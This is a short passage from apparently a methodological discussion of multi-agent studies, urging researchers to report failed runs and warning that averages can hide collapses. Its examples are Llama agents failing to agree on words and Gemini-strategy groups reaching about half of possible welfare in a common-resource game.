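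Researchers should report the runs that fail. 't Hoen and Bohte reported that 343 agents remained stuck in their harder bar problem. Flint and colleagues reported that large groups of Llama agents often failed to agree on a word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". In their mean-field equations, agreement on either "less" or "more" is unstable, which offers a possible explanation for that pair. Counting only the runs that ended in agreement would have left this behaviour out of the results.

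Averages can hide failures too. In the common-resource game, groups of 64 that used only Gemini's collective strategies reached about 50 per cent of the possible welfare on average. Every group could have done moderately well, or half could have done very well while the other half collapsed.
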